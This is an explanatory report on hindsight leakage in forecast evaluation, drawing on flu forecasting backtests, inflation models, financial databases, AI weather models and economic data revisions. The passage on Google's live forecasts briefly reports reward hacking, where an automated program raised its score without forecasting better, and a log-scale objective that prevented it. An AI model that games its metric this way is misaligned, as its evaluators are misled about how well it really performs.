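These nine cases account for 20% of the total gain, although they make up only 0.6% of the forecasts. Their average difference of 101 points adds up to about 910 points, out of about 4,580 for the whole season (an average of 3.2 points across 1,430 cases). Without them, the improvement would still be about 9%, so they are not enough to explain the result.

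In their main test, Bracher and Funk grouped all the cases by how much the last available data point eventually changed. Within each group, they divided Google Retrospective's mean WIS by the ensemble's, so a ratio below 1 means Google Retrospective did better.

| Eventual change in the last data point | Share of cases | Relative WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
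| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| More than 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

ERA had no advantage where the data barely changed, but a 31% advantage where the last figure changed by more than a quarter. A system that was 11% better at forecasting should have had some advantage in the first group too.

The result was similar when Bracher and Funk sorted the cases by the number of admissions added or removed. The relative WIS was 1.01 where the last figure changed by at most one admission and 0.81 where it changed by more than 25. The groups in between were again uneven, at 0.95, 0.99 and 0.91.

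This is strong evidence that leakage produced a large part of the gain, but the table alone cannot establish that it produced "virtually the whole" gain. Without the most heavily revised group, Google Retrospective still beat the ensemble by 7%. The rounded published ratios imply that this group supplied roughly half of the total gain. When the cases are sorted by number of admissions, the equivalent share is about three-quarters.

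The remaining gain could also come from leakage. Bracher and Funk sorted cases only by the last data point, and a file with a small correction there may have larger ones in earlier weeks. ERA also selected its programs using corrected data in every group. But some of the remaining gain could be skill, since heavily revised weeks may differ from others in ways unrelated to revisions. The table has no margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much weight to give a ratio of 0.92 or 0.95.

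A more direct test would be to rerun ERA's search for each week of 2024/25, using only the data available that week. Archives of earlier versions of the data make this possible. Bracher and Funk instead analysed existing forecasts, which shows where the advantage appeared but not exactly what ERA would have scored without it.

Aygün and colleagues made a second comparison that the re-analysis did not cover. They had ERA rebuild and combine other teams' forecasting methods, then tested the results on three forecast dates in April 2025. Fourteen of these models beat the CDC ensemble, a result featured in the paper's abstract. The best averaged a WIS of 11.63, compared with 12.85 for the ensemble. These models used the same May 1 data, so they may have had some of the same advantage, although fewer corrections would have arrived by then. Google Retrospective scored 14.39 over these dates, worse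 than the ensemble, so a model can still forecast badly from corrected data, even though such data make a good score easier to get.

The ERA case looks like an honest mistake. The team stated in the paper which data they used and gave their critics the material needed to find the problem. Bracher and Funk think the team probably underestimated how much the revisions mattered, and they note that other retrospective studies of these hubs regularly make the same error. Many of those studies list the use of corrected data as a limitation without measuring its effect.

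### The following season, forecast in real time

Google's next test was prospective, which avoided the problem because nobody could use corrections that the CDC had not yet published. In November 2025 Google began sending the CDC weekly flu forecasts for every US state, up to four weeks ahead. By the end of the year it had also joined the COVID-19 hub and a new hub for respiratory syncytial virus (RSV). The CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's flu model alongside those of universities and public health agencies.

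*Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search* (Martinson, Brenner and colleagues, 2026) found that Google's combined forecasts consistently matched or beat the CDC ensembles for the three diseases. *Empirical Research Assistance (ERA)* (Dorfman and Brenner, 2026) reported that Google had the best average accuracy over the season on all three. Bracher and Funk accept these results and describe the live performance as convincing.

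Some of the evidence comes from people close to the project. In April, Google Research (2026) said that the biostatistician Nicholas Reich both ran the public leaderboards for flu and COVID-19 and consulted on the project. Reich also co-authored the paper by Martinson and colleagues. RSV had no public leaderboard in April and Google relied on its own analysis, but by May 19 Dorfman and Brenner were citing public leaderboards for all three diseases. These connections give outsiders a reason to recalculate the scores, but they are less worrying than they would be in a backtest because Google had to commit to its forecasts before anyone could score them.

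The live result and the re-analysis concern different systems in different seasons, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. In 2024/25, ERA picked a single program for each forecasting period. For 2025/26, Google combined several machine-generated models into an ensemble. Combining forecasts often helps because the errors of different models partly cancel, which explains much of the CDC ensemble's strength. The newer system could therefore be better than the one Bracher and Funk examined.

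Rankings also change from year to year. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting*, a review of the CDC's flu forecasting challenge, found that performance varied by season and that no type of model was consistently best. A system that tied with the CDC ensemble one winter could beat it the next without having improved.

The scoring also changed. In the 2024/25 study, Aygün and colleagues averaged the WIS on ordinary counts, which gives large states the most influence. A forecast that is 10% too low is off by 10 admissions in a state with 100 and by 100 in a state with 1,000. The rankings Google Research published in April 2026 used logarithms of the counts, which makes those two errors equal. The 11% gain and the later rankings therefore don't measure quite the same thing. Martinson and colleagues also found, in retrospective experiments, that having the system optimise a log-scale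 measure prevented reward hacking, in which a program raises its score without doing the task better.

Strong live performance in 2025/26 at most makes it more plausible that the earlier system had some skill. It can't confirm the size of the gain in 2024/25. According to Bracher and Funk, matching the CDC ensemble would have been impressive enough, since it draws on the work of dozens of expert teams. The live season is much better evidence that Google's current system forecasts well, and that would be true even if nobody had questioned the backtest.

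### Machine learning and the Phillips curve

Corrected data do not always distort a comparison this much. Economists have long used the Phillips curve, a relationship between unemployment and inflation, to forecast prices. Some studies find that machine-learning models do better, but these studies usually test both on today's revised data. Agyekum and Obese checked whether machine learning still does better when the models have only the original figures.

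Agyekum and Obese forecast US consumer price inflation 3, 6 and 12 months ahead, starting in 2007. Their version of the Phillips curve used current inflation and the gap between unemployment and its average over the previous five years. The four machine-learning models also used payrolls, economic output, an interest-rate spread and a second measure of inflation, the personal consumption expenditures (PCE) price index. They ran every model twice, on original and then on revised data, and scored both runs against the same final inflation figures.

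They first measured how often each series is revised and by how much. The sizes in this table are the differences, in percentage points, between the first and latest values of year-over-year growth.

| Series | Average revisions per value | Share of values ever revised | Standard deviation of revisions | Largest revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 1.9 | 58% | – | – |
| Consumer prices | 5.0 | 97% | 0.10 | 0.35 |
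| Payrolls | 12.9 | 99.7% | 0.40 | 1.03 |
| PCE prices | 10.7 | 99.7% | 3.18 | 11.15 |
| Economic output (GDP) | 10.3 | 99% | 4.51 | 15.13 |

The next table compares the typical error of each machine-learning model with that of the Phillips curve. A negative number means the machine-learning model had smaller errors. The percentages come from the root-mean-squared errors that Agyekum and Obese report.

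| Model | 3 months, original | 3 months, revised | 6 months, original | 6 months, revised | 12 months, original | 12 months, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | +9% | +7% | −9% | −7% | −2% | −7% |
| Gradient boosting | +4% | +2% | −35% | −33% | −33% | −25% |
| Elastic net | +8% | +1% | +6% | −1% | +3% | −9% |
| Support vector regression | +34% | +25% | +2% | −4% | −13% | −14% |

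The best machine-learning model, gradient boosting, builds its forecast from many small decision trees, each correcting some of the errors of the earlier ones. Its advantage at 6 and 12 months was slightly larger on the original figures than on the revised ones, so it did not depend on revised data.

In nine of the twelve comparisons, revised data made machine learning look better relative to the Phillips curve. Elastic net, a form of linear regression that shrinks the influence of weak predictors, beat the Phillips curve by 9% at 12 months on revised data but lost to it by 3% on the original data. A researcher who tested elastic net only on the revised data would have wrongly concluded that it had been more accurate than the Phillips curve in practice.

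These differences could easily be due to chance. Agyekum and Obese tested whether each model's errors differed between original and revised data, and found no significant difference in 23 of 24 tests. They discarded the other result as a numerical fault. Only one of the twelve comparisons between machine learning and the Phillips curve was significant even at the lenient 10% level, about what one would expect from chance alone. The inflation surge that began in 2021 also produced a large share of the errors, so the study's 200 or so forecasts per horizon provide less evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would.

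Revisions mattered less in this comparison than in the ERA case for two reasons. Both methods had the same data in each run, so any help from the corrections went to both. Also, the most useful input, the latest inflation rate, hardly changes after its first release, whereas in the hospital data the latest count changed by more than a quarter in almost a fifth of cases.

Revised data barely changed the random forest's overall accuracy but had a larger effect on which inputs the model seemed to use. Agyekum and Obese measured this with SHAP, a method that splits each prediction into contributions from each input. At the 3-month horizon, PCE inflation had an average contribution of 0.04 on original data, ranking sixth of nine inputs, and 0.78 on revised data, ranking first. The contribution of current consumer price inflation fell from 0.83 to 0.22.

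Agyekum and Obese interpret this as hindsight. They argue that PCE figures become informative only after revision, so a model trained on revised data relies on a signal that a live forecaster never had. If so, someone who studied the revised-data model to learn what drives inflation forecasts would be misled.

There may be a simpler explanation. The PCE and GDP revisions in the first table are implausibly large for ordinary corrections. In Agyekum and Obese's example, successive estimates of US economic growth in the first quarter of 2022 were −1.4%, −1.5% and −1.6%. A standard deviation of 4.5 points suggests something else changed between releases.

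An apparent revision could come from a change of base year. Statistical agencies periodically change the year in which a price index equals 100, which rescales every value in the series without changing the growth rates. Suppose an index stood at 120.0 a year ago and has risen 2% to 122.4, but the agency has since switched to a new base that divides all values by 1.06. It publishes the latest figure as 115.5. Dividing that by the old 120.0 gives a fall of 3.8% instead of a rise of 2%, so the growth rate later appears to have been revised by 5.8 percentage points.

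The direction of the revisions fits this explanation. Moving to a more recent base year lowers a price index and usually raises output measured in constant dollars. First estimates that mix the two bases would therefore understate PCE inflation and overstate GDP growth. On average, Agyekum and Obese's revisions raised PCE inflation by 1.4 points and lowered GDP growth by 1.8 points.

If the models' original-data inputs were built the same way, the random forest may have ignored PCE inflation because the series contained false jumps. The change in its ranking would then come from mixing vintages, like the apparent loss of 974,000 jobs when one subtracts an old payroll level from a new one. Researchers could check by calculating each growth rate from a single vintage and rerunning the comparison.

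### Financial databases that change after the fact

Investors use backtests to estimate what a trading strategy would have earned. Even if the market prices in a backtest are accurate, the other data used to choose the trades may have been revised since. The simulated strategy then buys and sells on information that no trader had at the time.

Analyst recommendations are one well-documented example. In *Rewriting History* (2009), Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston compared seven copies of I/B/E/S, a widely used database of recommendations, obtained between 2000 and 2007. From one copy to the next, between 1.6% and 21.7% of the matching records had changed. Some recommendations were different, some records had appeared or disappeared, and some no longer named the analyst. The changes were related to the analyst's reputation, the size and status of the broker, and how bold the recommendation was.

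Suppose a strategy puts equal amounts into ten stocks that an analyst rated "buy". Nine rise by 5% and one falls by 60%, so the strategy loses 1.5%. If a later copy of the database lists the stock that fell as a "hold", the simulated strategy skips it and gains 5%. A change in the other direction would make the strategy look worse. Ljungqvist, Malloy and Marston found that the changes affected both the measured profits from following recommendations and tests of whether some analysts are consistently good at picking stocks. Those tests are affected because a bad call drops out of an analyst's history when the analyst's name is removed from it.

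Company accounts can also change because the company admits they were wrong. Enron, the US energy company that collapsed in 2001, restated several years of earnings as its accounting fraud came to light. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) use this restatement as an example of later information contaminating financial backtests, and note that many data repositories no longer report the original values.

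A strategy that picked stocks in mid-2000 by their 1999 earnings would have used Enron's inflated figures. In a backtest on restated accounts, it uses the lower, corrected earnings and may leave the company out. If the strategy holds 50 stocks in equal amounts, avoiding one that becomes worthless adds two percentage points to its simulated return. The strategy then seems to have detected the fraud, but only because the backtest used corrections that weren't available in mid-2000.

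Even accounts that are never revised can leak future information into a backtest if the database dates them before they were published. A company whose financial year ends on December 31 may not publish its results until March. If the backtest makes them available on December 31, the simulated trader gets them months before the market did.

The benchmarks for judging a strategy can also change. Many researchers use the Fama–French factors, monthly returns that measure, for example, how much small companies outperformed large ones, or cheap stocks outperformed expensive ones. They subtract the return that these factors explain from the return of a fund or strategy, and treat the remainder, called alpha, as a measure of the value that the manager or method added. In *Noisy Factors*, Akey, Robertson and Simutin found that the factor returns for the same months differed depending on when researchers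 had downloaded them, by enough to affect estimates of alpha.

Suppose a strategy earned 0.80% a month and moved one-for-one with the factor for cheap stocks. If the older file gives that factor an average return of 0.30% a month, the strategy's alpha is 0.50% a month. If a newer file lowers the factor's return to 0.20%, alpha rises to 0.60%, an increase of more than one percentage point a year, even though the strategy's trades and earnings haven't changed.

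Revised factor returns cause hindsight leakage when a strategy trades on them, for instance by buying cheap stocks after months in which such stocks did well. The revisions can change which months qualify, so the backtest can include trades that an investor following the same rule at the time would not have made. Using the revised returns only to evaluate the strategy's performance is not leakage, because they don't affect its trades.

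## Weather models and a reference record built from later observations

In weather forecasting, hindsight leakage can occur even when nobody revises the record. The standard record of past weather is an estimate based partly on observations made up to nine hours after the moment it describes. An AI model that starts a test forecast from that record has information that no live forecaster had.

### How scientists reconstruct past weather

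Weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites measure only part of the atmosphere, so forecasting centres fill the gaps with a weather model. A centre compares a short forecast, made from its previous estimate of the atmosphere, with observations from a period of several hours called the *assimilation window*. It then produces a new estimate that fits both as well as possible. This estimate, called an *analysis*, gives the temperature, wind, humidity and other conditions at every point of a global grid, and the centre's next forecast starts from it.

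A *reanalysis* applies this procedure to past decades, using one version of the model throughout. The standard one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and has hourly estimates back to 1940. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used set of tests for AI weather models, cautions that ERA5 stays close to observations but is still a model simulation.

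Researchers train most AI weather models on ERA5, and often also start test forecasts from it and score them against it. *Half-precision inference of AI weather prediction models* (2026), which tested whether lower-precision arithmetic makes forecasts worse, used ERA5 both to start forecasts and to score them. This did little harm because the study compared each model with a lower-precision version of itself. The choice matters more when an AI model is compared with a physics-based model that started from different data.

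### Observations from after the forecast begins

ERA5 uses 12-hour windows. For its live forecasts, ECMWF makes separate *operational analyses* with 6-hour windows. The *look-ahead* is the time from the start of the forecast to the end of the window. All times are in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC).

| Forecast start | ERA5 window | ERA5 look-ahead | Operational window | Operational look-ahead |
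|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00 | 21:00 to 09:00 | 9 hours | 21:00 to 03:00 | 3 hours |
| 06:00 | 21:00 to 09:00 | 3 hours | 03:00 to 09:00 | 3 hours |
| 12:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 9 hours | 09:00 to 15:00 | 3 hours |
| 18:00 | 09:00 to 21:00 | 3 hours | 15:00 to 21:00 | 3 hours |

Suppose a satellite finds a storm at 08:00 that is 50 km further east than expected. To fit that measurement, ERA5 also shifts the storm in its estimate for midnight. A test forecast that starts from this estimate therefore begins with the storm in a more accurate position. The operational analysis for midnight does not include the measurement, because it uses only observations made up to 03:00.

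A three-hour look-ahead is legitimate in live forecasting because ECMWF waits for those observations. According to Rasp and colleagues, ECMWF's forecasts come out 5.75 to 7 hours after their nominal start, so the midnight forecast is available by about 07:00. ERA5's window for midnight runs until 09:00, two hours after that forecast is available. Live forecasters could not start from ERA5 in any case, because the preliminary version appears about five days late and the final version after two to three months (Seo, Brenowitz and colleagues, 2026, *Domain-Adaptive Data Assimilation for Global AI Weather Forecasting*).

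### How much the extra hours are worth

Small errors at the start of a weather forecast grow quickly. Gupta, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026), in *HealDA*, approximate the growth as

error after time t ≈ initial error × e^((λ + δλ)t),

where λ is the atmosphere's own rate of error growth and δλ is the extra growth due to faults in the model. The value of λ corresponds to errors roughly doubling each day. At that rate, a forecast with a six-hour head start would have about 16% less error, since 2^(−0.25) is 0.84. The benefit shrinks at longer range, because error growth slows as errors become large.

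The clearest measurement comes from a physics-based model. *On some limitations of current data-driven weather forecasting models* (Bonavita, 2023) compares forecasts that ECMWF's model made from 6-hour windows with forecasts it made from 12-hour windows. The longer windows gave an advantage of about six hours, meaning a five-day forecast was about as accurate as a forecast for four days and 18 hours made from the shorter windows. Since the forecasting model was the same, the gain came from the starting data. Gupta and colleagues equate a 24-hour improvement with a decade of traditional model development, which would make six hours worth about two and a half years.

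For AI models, the evidence suggests a modest but lasting gain. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022), in *GraphCast*, tested Google DeepMind's model of that name from all four start times and found that it did visibly better from 00:00 and 12:00, with the improvement persisting at longer lead times. Rasp and colleagues put the difference at up to 5% of the model's typical error. Pasche, Wider and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Deep-Learning Weather Forecast Models on Recent High-Impact Extreme Events*, cite the same results as showing a small effect, "particularly for long lead times". These descriptions are compatible, since a difference of a few percent can last for ten days and still be small.

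Some of that difference may have another cause. Lam and colleagues found that ECMWF's physics model also tended to have smaller errors at 00:00 and 12:00, although its look-ahead is always three hours. Still, *GenCast* (2023) reports a consistent advantage from the longer look-ahead for a later DeepMind model. Gupta and colleagues estimate that forecasts from ERA5 gain about three to six hours of lead time at 00:00 and 12:00, though elsewhere they write that differences in look-ahead can be worth 12 hours or more. A gain of this size could easily change which of two closely matched models scores better.

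The windows also explain why the AI models' errors zigzagged every six hours when Rasp and colleagues plotted them relative to ECMWF's. For a forecast from 00:00 to 06:00, the start and the target belong to the same ERA5 window, so the AI model only has to reproduce the behavior of the weather model behind ERA5. The target at 12:00 belongs to the next window, which contains new observations, so the AI model also has to predict their effect.

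### Making the start equal

Lam and colleagues dealt with the problem by starting GraphCast only at 06:00 and 18:00, when ERA5's look-ahead is three hours. They also scored it only at 12-hour intervals, so the targets fell at 06:00 and 18:00 too. Otherwise, a six-hour forecast from 06:00 could have been harder for GraphCast, because its target would have had nine hours of look-ahead while ECMWF's would have had three.

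The match is incomplete because ECMWF's archived forecasts from 06:00 and 18:00 extend only 3.75 days. Beyond that, Lam and colleagues had to use ECMWF forecasts from 00:00 and 12:00, which they expected to favour ECMWF slightly. *GenCast* used the same start times for its main results. WeatherBench 2 kept 00:00 and 12:00, partly because some important comparison forecasts exist only for those times. Its scores for AI models that start from ERA5 therefore still include the longer look-ahead. For a fairer comparison, WeatherBench 2 also provides forecasts that ECMWF ran from ERA5 using an older version of its physics model.

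Testers can also start the AI model from the operational analysis. Bonavita did this with Pangu-Weather, an AI model from Huawei, using forecasts from October 2018 to March 2019. Even without the extra observations, Pangu-Weather's errors were similar to those of ECMWF's single physics forecast for the first three days and marginally smaller from day three to day ten. Bonavita attributes at least part of this lead to the model's smooth forecasts, which avoid large misses but lose physical detail. From day three to day ten, Pangu-Weather's errors were significantly larger than those of ECMWF's ensemble mean, which averages a set of forecasts started from slightly different initial conditions.

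Rasp and colleagues found very similar scores for GraphCast and Pangu-Weather whether they started from ERA5 or from operational analyses, so look-ahead is unlikely to explain most of the models' success. The comparison doesn't measure how much look-ahead helps, because the two starting points also differ in other ways. According to *AIFS-SUBS* (2026), ERA5 has a resolution of about 31 km and comes from an older version of ECMWF's model, while the current operational analysis has a resolution of about 9 km. The operational analysis's higher resolution and newer model could offset its lack of later observations.

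Switching the starting data can also put the AI model at a disadvantage. Seo and colleagues started four models from ERA5, from the US weather service's analysis and from an AI-generated analysis, and scored all the forecasts against ERA5. The forecasts started from ERA5 generally had the smallest errors. All 24 test forecasts began at 06:00, when ERA5 uses observations from only the next three hours, so the extra six hours cannot explain the result. They attribute it to a mismatch between the new starting data and the models' training data.

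The fix proposed by Seo and colleagues adjusts the starting data to suit the AI model, but it uses observations from up to six hours after the forecast begins. They acknowledge that the experiment does not match the timing of existing systems. The improvement they report is therefore not yet evidence of what a live forecaster would gain.

### Scoring a model against its own training data

Look-ahead affects the start of a forecast. An AI model can also gain an advantage when the forecast is scored, if testers use the same record it learned to reproduce. ERA5 contains errors. Its rainfall, for example, can differ greatly from rain gauge measurements, and *Error in ERA5 2m Temperature identified using GraphCast* (2026) reports a fault in its air temperatures near the ground. A model can learn in training on ERA5 to exploit such errors, scoring well by repeating them.

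Suppose a thermometer on a mountain reads 10.0°C. ERA5's coarse grid smooths out the peak and gives 11.0°C, while the operational analysis gives 10.2°C. An AI model trained on ERA5 forecasts 11.3°C, and a physics model forecasts 10.5°C. The AI model's error is smaller than the physics model's when measured against ERA5 (0.3 degrees compared with 0.5), but larger when measured against the operational analysis (1.1 compared with 0.3) or the thermometer (1.3 compared with 0.5).

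Testers often respond by scoring each system against its own analysis. Otherwise, as Lam and colleagues note, ECMWF's forecast would have an error at the moment it started, because its analysis differs from ERA5. But the systems are then scored against different records, and if one is smoother, it is easier to predict. For example, wind speeds at two neighbouring points might be 4 and 12 metres per second, while a smoother record gives 8 for both. A forecast of 8 for both would be perfect against the smoother record but wrong by 4 at each point against the detailed one.

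Gupta and colleagues found that scoring each system's forecasts against a different record can matter more than look-ahead. It can shift the results by about a day of accuracy in favour of the system with the blurrier record, which is usually the AI model. They criticise an earlier study for assuming that a standard score for probability forecasts remains fair when each system has its own record.

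### Comparisons against more than one record

Several 2026 studies scored forecasts against both ERA5 and operational analyses to see whether the rankings changed. In *ExtremePhysBench* (2026), which tests how well models capture the structure of extreme weather, the US Global Forecast System scored 26.82 out of 100 against ERA5 and 30.33 against its own analyses. The AI models, which started from ERA5 and were scored against it, ranged from 35.51 to 46.03. Scoring the US system against its own analyses narrowed its gap to the weakest AI model by about 40% and its gap to the strongest by about 18%. Part of the remaining gap may come from the different starting data.

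The ranking was less stable in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (2026). AI models trained on ECMWF's operational data clearly beat its physics model when scored against operational analyses. Against ERA5, the results varied by measure, and the AI models lost most of their advantage in mountainous areas. Another model came last against the operational analyses but clearly beat the physics model against ERA5. A model can therefore gain an advantage from being scored against the record it was trained on, and a ranking based on one record may not hold on another.

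*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) came closer to removing both advantages at once. Its main test started the AI models from ERA5 and scored all forecasts against ERA5, with 702 start times in 2020. GraphCast and another AI model, FuXi, gave the most informative forecasts of extremes in most settings. In a second test, GraphCast and Pangu-Weather started from operational analyses, and forecasts were scored against those analyses. The results were broadly consistent with those of the first test.

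GraphCast's training may have included the test year used in that second test. Pasche and colleagues describe its public operational version as fine-tuned, or trained further, on ECMWF data from 2016 to 2021. The overlap depends on whether Biegert and colleagues' forecasts came from that version, which needs checking. Pangu-Weather does not raise this concern, because its training data ended in 2017 and it was not fine-tuned.

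### Live hurricane forecasts

Live forecasts avoid the look-ahead problem. Hurricane tracks also provide a test that doesn't depend on ERA5's grid, because forecasters can measure the distance between a storm's predicted and actual positions.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model has done very well on this test. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports results through September 6, 2026, compiled by James Franklin, a former branch chief at the US National Hurricane Center. DeepMind's track forecasts beat every other publicly available model in the comparison across the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific. They beat the center's official forecasts at most lead times for the second year in a row, by up to 30% at five days.

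The comparison with the official forecast is slightly uneven, because the center deliberately gives up some accuracy to avoid sudden changes that could disrupt evacuations. DeepMind's forecasts for Hurricane Lowell shifted a lot at first, although their track errors were by far the smallest. But DeepMind also beat competing computer models, which don't have to be consistent from one forecast to the next.

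In October, the model also correctly predicted from the outset that Hurricane Isaias would hit the western Florida Panhandle. Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, reports that conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. One storm is weak evidence, but this forecast is consistent with the results from the rest of the season.

This record shows that an AI model can forecast tracks extremely well without ERA5's later observations. Like Google's live COVID-19 forecasts, it cannot show how much an earlier backtest exaggerated a different model's skill. It also doesn't show that every AI model or every kind of forecast is reliable, a point Lowry (2026) makes in *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*. DeepMind only kept pace with the official forecasts of storm intensity in 2026, and a system that combines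 and corrects several models did better.

ECMWF's AI model showed promise in predicting storm tracks in 2025 but was worse at predicting intensity than a simple historical average. In August 2026 the centre introduced a correction that cut the intensity error to a third of its previous level in backtests on the 2025 season. Live forecasts will show whether it works as well on new storms.

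## Predicting revisions and choosing which release counts

A live forecast cannot use later observations, but its score still depends on which version of the record the organiser scores it against. If that is a revised version, a forecaster can gain by predicting how the publisher will correct its figures. How well this works depends on why the figures change.

### News and noise

Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, describe two extreme kinds of revision. A statistics agency has to publish its first figure before all the data have arrived. If it makes the best possible estimate from the data it has, the figure will later change only because of information that nobody had at the time. They call this kind of revision *news*. If the agency instead publishes a raw measurement that contains errors, perhaps because the early sample was small or unrepresentative, later revisions remove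 the errors, which Mankiw and Shapiro call *noise*.

Let F be the first release and M the mature value. The two cases are

news: M = F + n, where n is uncorrelated with F;

noise: F = M + e, where e is uncorrelated with M.

Both n and e average zero. The revision, M − F, is n in the first case and −e in the second.

Under noise, an unusually high first release probably contains a positive error, so the agency is likely to revise it down. Under news, the agency has already allowed for this, so the first release doesn't help predict the direction of the revision.

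Even a careful agency can publish noisy first figures. *News and Noise in G-7 GDP Announcements* (Faust, Rogers and Wright, 2000) gives the example of an agency that can measure economic output from production, incomes or spending. The production data arrive first, so the agency publishes a figure based on them and reconciles it with the other two measures later. Even if all three measures are unbiased and equally accurate, the reconciliation will tend to pull extreme first figures back towards normal, which a forecaster can predict.

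To find out which kind of revision a series has, economists run a regression on past releases:

M − F = α + βF + u.

If the revisions are pure news, α and β are both zero. If they are noise, β is negative. *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019) pairs this regression with a second one that has M on the right-hand side instead of F. The slope in that regression should be zero if the revisions are noise. Many series fail both tests, which means their revisions mix news and noise, and with little data a series can pass both.

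A quicker check is to compare how much the two versions vary. If revisions are news, mature values vary more than first releases, because a good estimate varies less than the value it estimates. If revisions are noise, first releases vary more, because they include errors that the revisions remove.

### Gaining accuracy without knowing the economy

Suppose revisions are noise, and measure growth as a difference from its long-run average. The mature values have a variance of 4 and the errors in the first release have a variance of 1. The slope of the regression is then

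β = −1 / (4 + 1) = −0.2,

so the best guess at the mature value is F − 0.2F, or 0.8F. If the first release is 5 points above average, the forecaster predicts 4.

A forecaster who repeats the first release has a mean squared error of 1.0, the variance of e. If the forecaster instead shrinks the first release by a fifth, the error is M − 0.8F = 0.2M − 0.8e, and the mean squared error is 0.04 × 4 + 0.64 × 1 = 0.8. This reduces the mean squared error by 20% using only the agency's past releases.

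When revisions are news, shrinking the first release makes the prediction less accurate. If the first release F has a variance of 4 and the revision n has a variance of 1, using the first release unchanged again gives a mean squared error of 1.0. Shrinking it by a fifth makes the error 0.2F + n, which raises the mean squared error to 0.04 × 4 + 1 = 1.16.

Shrinking the first release is legitimate when the announced target is a mature value, but the resulting score is easy to misread. A system that beats the first release by 20% may predict the economy well, or it may have learned only that the agency's early figures are too extreme. A tester can tell which by also scoring the shrunken first release as a baseline.

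A forecaster who does understand the economy can do better still. In a formula that Clements and Galvão set out, the forecaster starts from a prediction p, based on earlier data, and moves part of the way towards the first release:

estimate = p + γ(F − p), where γ = σₚ² / (σₚ² + σₑ²).

Here σₚ² is the variance of the prediction's errors and σₑ² is the variance of the errors in the first release. If p is just the long-run average, σₚ² is 4 and the formula gives the 0.8 from the example. If an economic model reduces σₚ² to 1, the prediction and the first release should get equal weight, and the mean squared error falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Knowing only the agency's habits reduces it from 1.0 to 0.8.

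### How predictable real revisions are

Mankiw and Shapiro found large revisions to estimates of US gross national product from late 1975 to the end of 1982. If the estimate made 15 days after the quarter showed no growth, there was still an 18% chance that the final figure would show growth above 2% a year. But the early estimates, interest rates and stock prices did little to predict the revisions. The one revision that was clearly predictable, between the estimates made 45 and 75 days after the quarter, was small. Mankiw and Shapiro acknowledge that, with only 29 quarters of data, their tests could have missed a moderate pattern.

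Faust and colleagues extended the test to seven countries, using data that ran to 1997 and in some cases began in 1965. They also checked whether a forecaster could have used the pattern to improve on the first release. For each quarter, they estimated the regression using only earlier quarters, used it to adjust the new first release, and compared the result with the final figure.

| Country | Slope β | Share of revision variance explained | Mean squared error, first release | Mean squared error, adjusted | Change |
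|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −0.52 | 52% | 1.30 | 0.62 | −52% |
| Germany | −0.48 | 40% | 1.16 | 0.74 | −37% |
| Japan | −0.41 | 42% | 0.59 | 0.38 | −35% |
| Italy | −0.64 | 62% | 0.34 | 0.23 | −31% |
| Canada | −0.39 | 27% | 0.64 | 0.47 | −27% |
| United States | −0.10 | 2% | 0.29 | 0.31 | +7% |
| France | −0.24 | 7% | – | – | – |

The British figures were much like the noise example. The first release for the first quarter of 1971 showed the economy shrinking by 4.7% in three months. The regression implies an upward revision of about 2.9 points, to −1.8%, and the later figure was −1.2%. In the United States, where revisions are closer to news, the adjustment made the estimates slightly worse.

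The gains in the table are probably somewhat too large. Faust and colleagues took their final figures from a 1999 edition of the data but assumed that each was available a year after the first release. Their simulated forecasts may therefore have used corrections that the agencies made much later, which is a mild case of hindsight leakage. The differences were statistically significant only for Japan and the United Kingdom. Agencies have also changed their methods since, and they can remove patterns that forecasters exploit.

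In Japan, election timing also helped predict revisions. The last growth figure before a national election was later revised down by about 0.3 percentage points more than other figures were, or over a full point at an annual rate. Faust and colleagues found the effect mostly in investment, so the cause may be that companies postponed projects until after the vote and the agency's early estimates did not anticipate this, rather than political manipulation.

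Later work is less reassuring about US data. Aruoba (2008), in *Data Revisions are not Well-Behaved*, found that revisions to major US series do not average zero and that forecasters could have predicted them from information available at the first release. The working-paper version adds that professional forecasters ignored this predictability. Clements and Galvão report a test of 25 US series from 1970 to 2007 in which revisions looked like news in nine series, like noise in seven, and like neither in the other nine. Croushore and Stark, whose results Faust and colleagues summarise, found that revisions to US consumer spending were unrelated to the first release for about a year, then became weakly predictable.

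These results do not contradict the finding that US output revisions are mostly news, because they cover more series and, in Aruoba's case, draw on more information. A revision that is unrelated to the first release can still be predictable from other information.

Modern forecasters use such patterns openly. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, converts an existing forecast of the first release into a range for a named later release. The method uses essentially the regression above, with a separate intercept for each calendar month. It can learn from every past revision, including those for months with no recorded forecast. For the PCE price index, that gave it a median of 258 revisions, compared with 49 if each had needed a matching forecast.

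Across four US inflation series, Kuang's method had interval scores 27–28% lower (lower is better) than a model that forecasts the successive releases jointly. A version that gave more weight to recent data covered 124 of 134 outcomes, as many as the joint model, with ranges about a third narrower.

### Predicting the payroll benchmark

Payroll revisions have almost no consistent bias to exploit. The Cleveland Fed calculates that between 1980 and 2025 the benchmark revision to a month's job growth averaged −4,500 jobs, with the middle half of revisions between −59,000 and +57,000. A forecaster who always subtracted a few thousand jobs from the estimate would have gained almost nothing.

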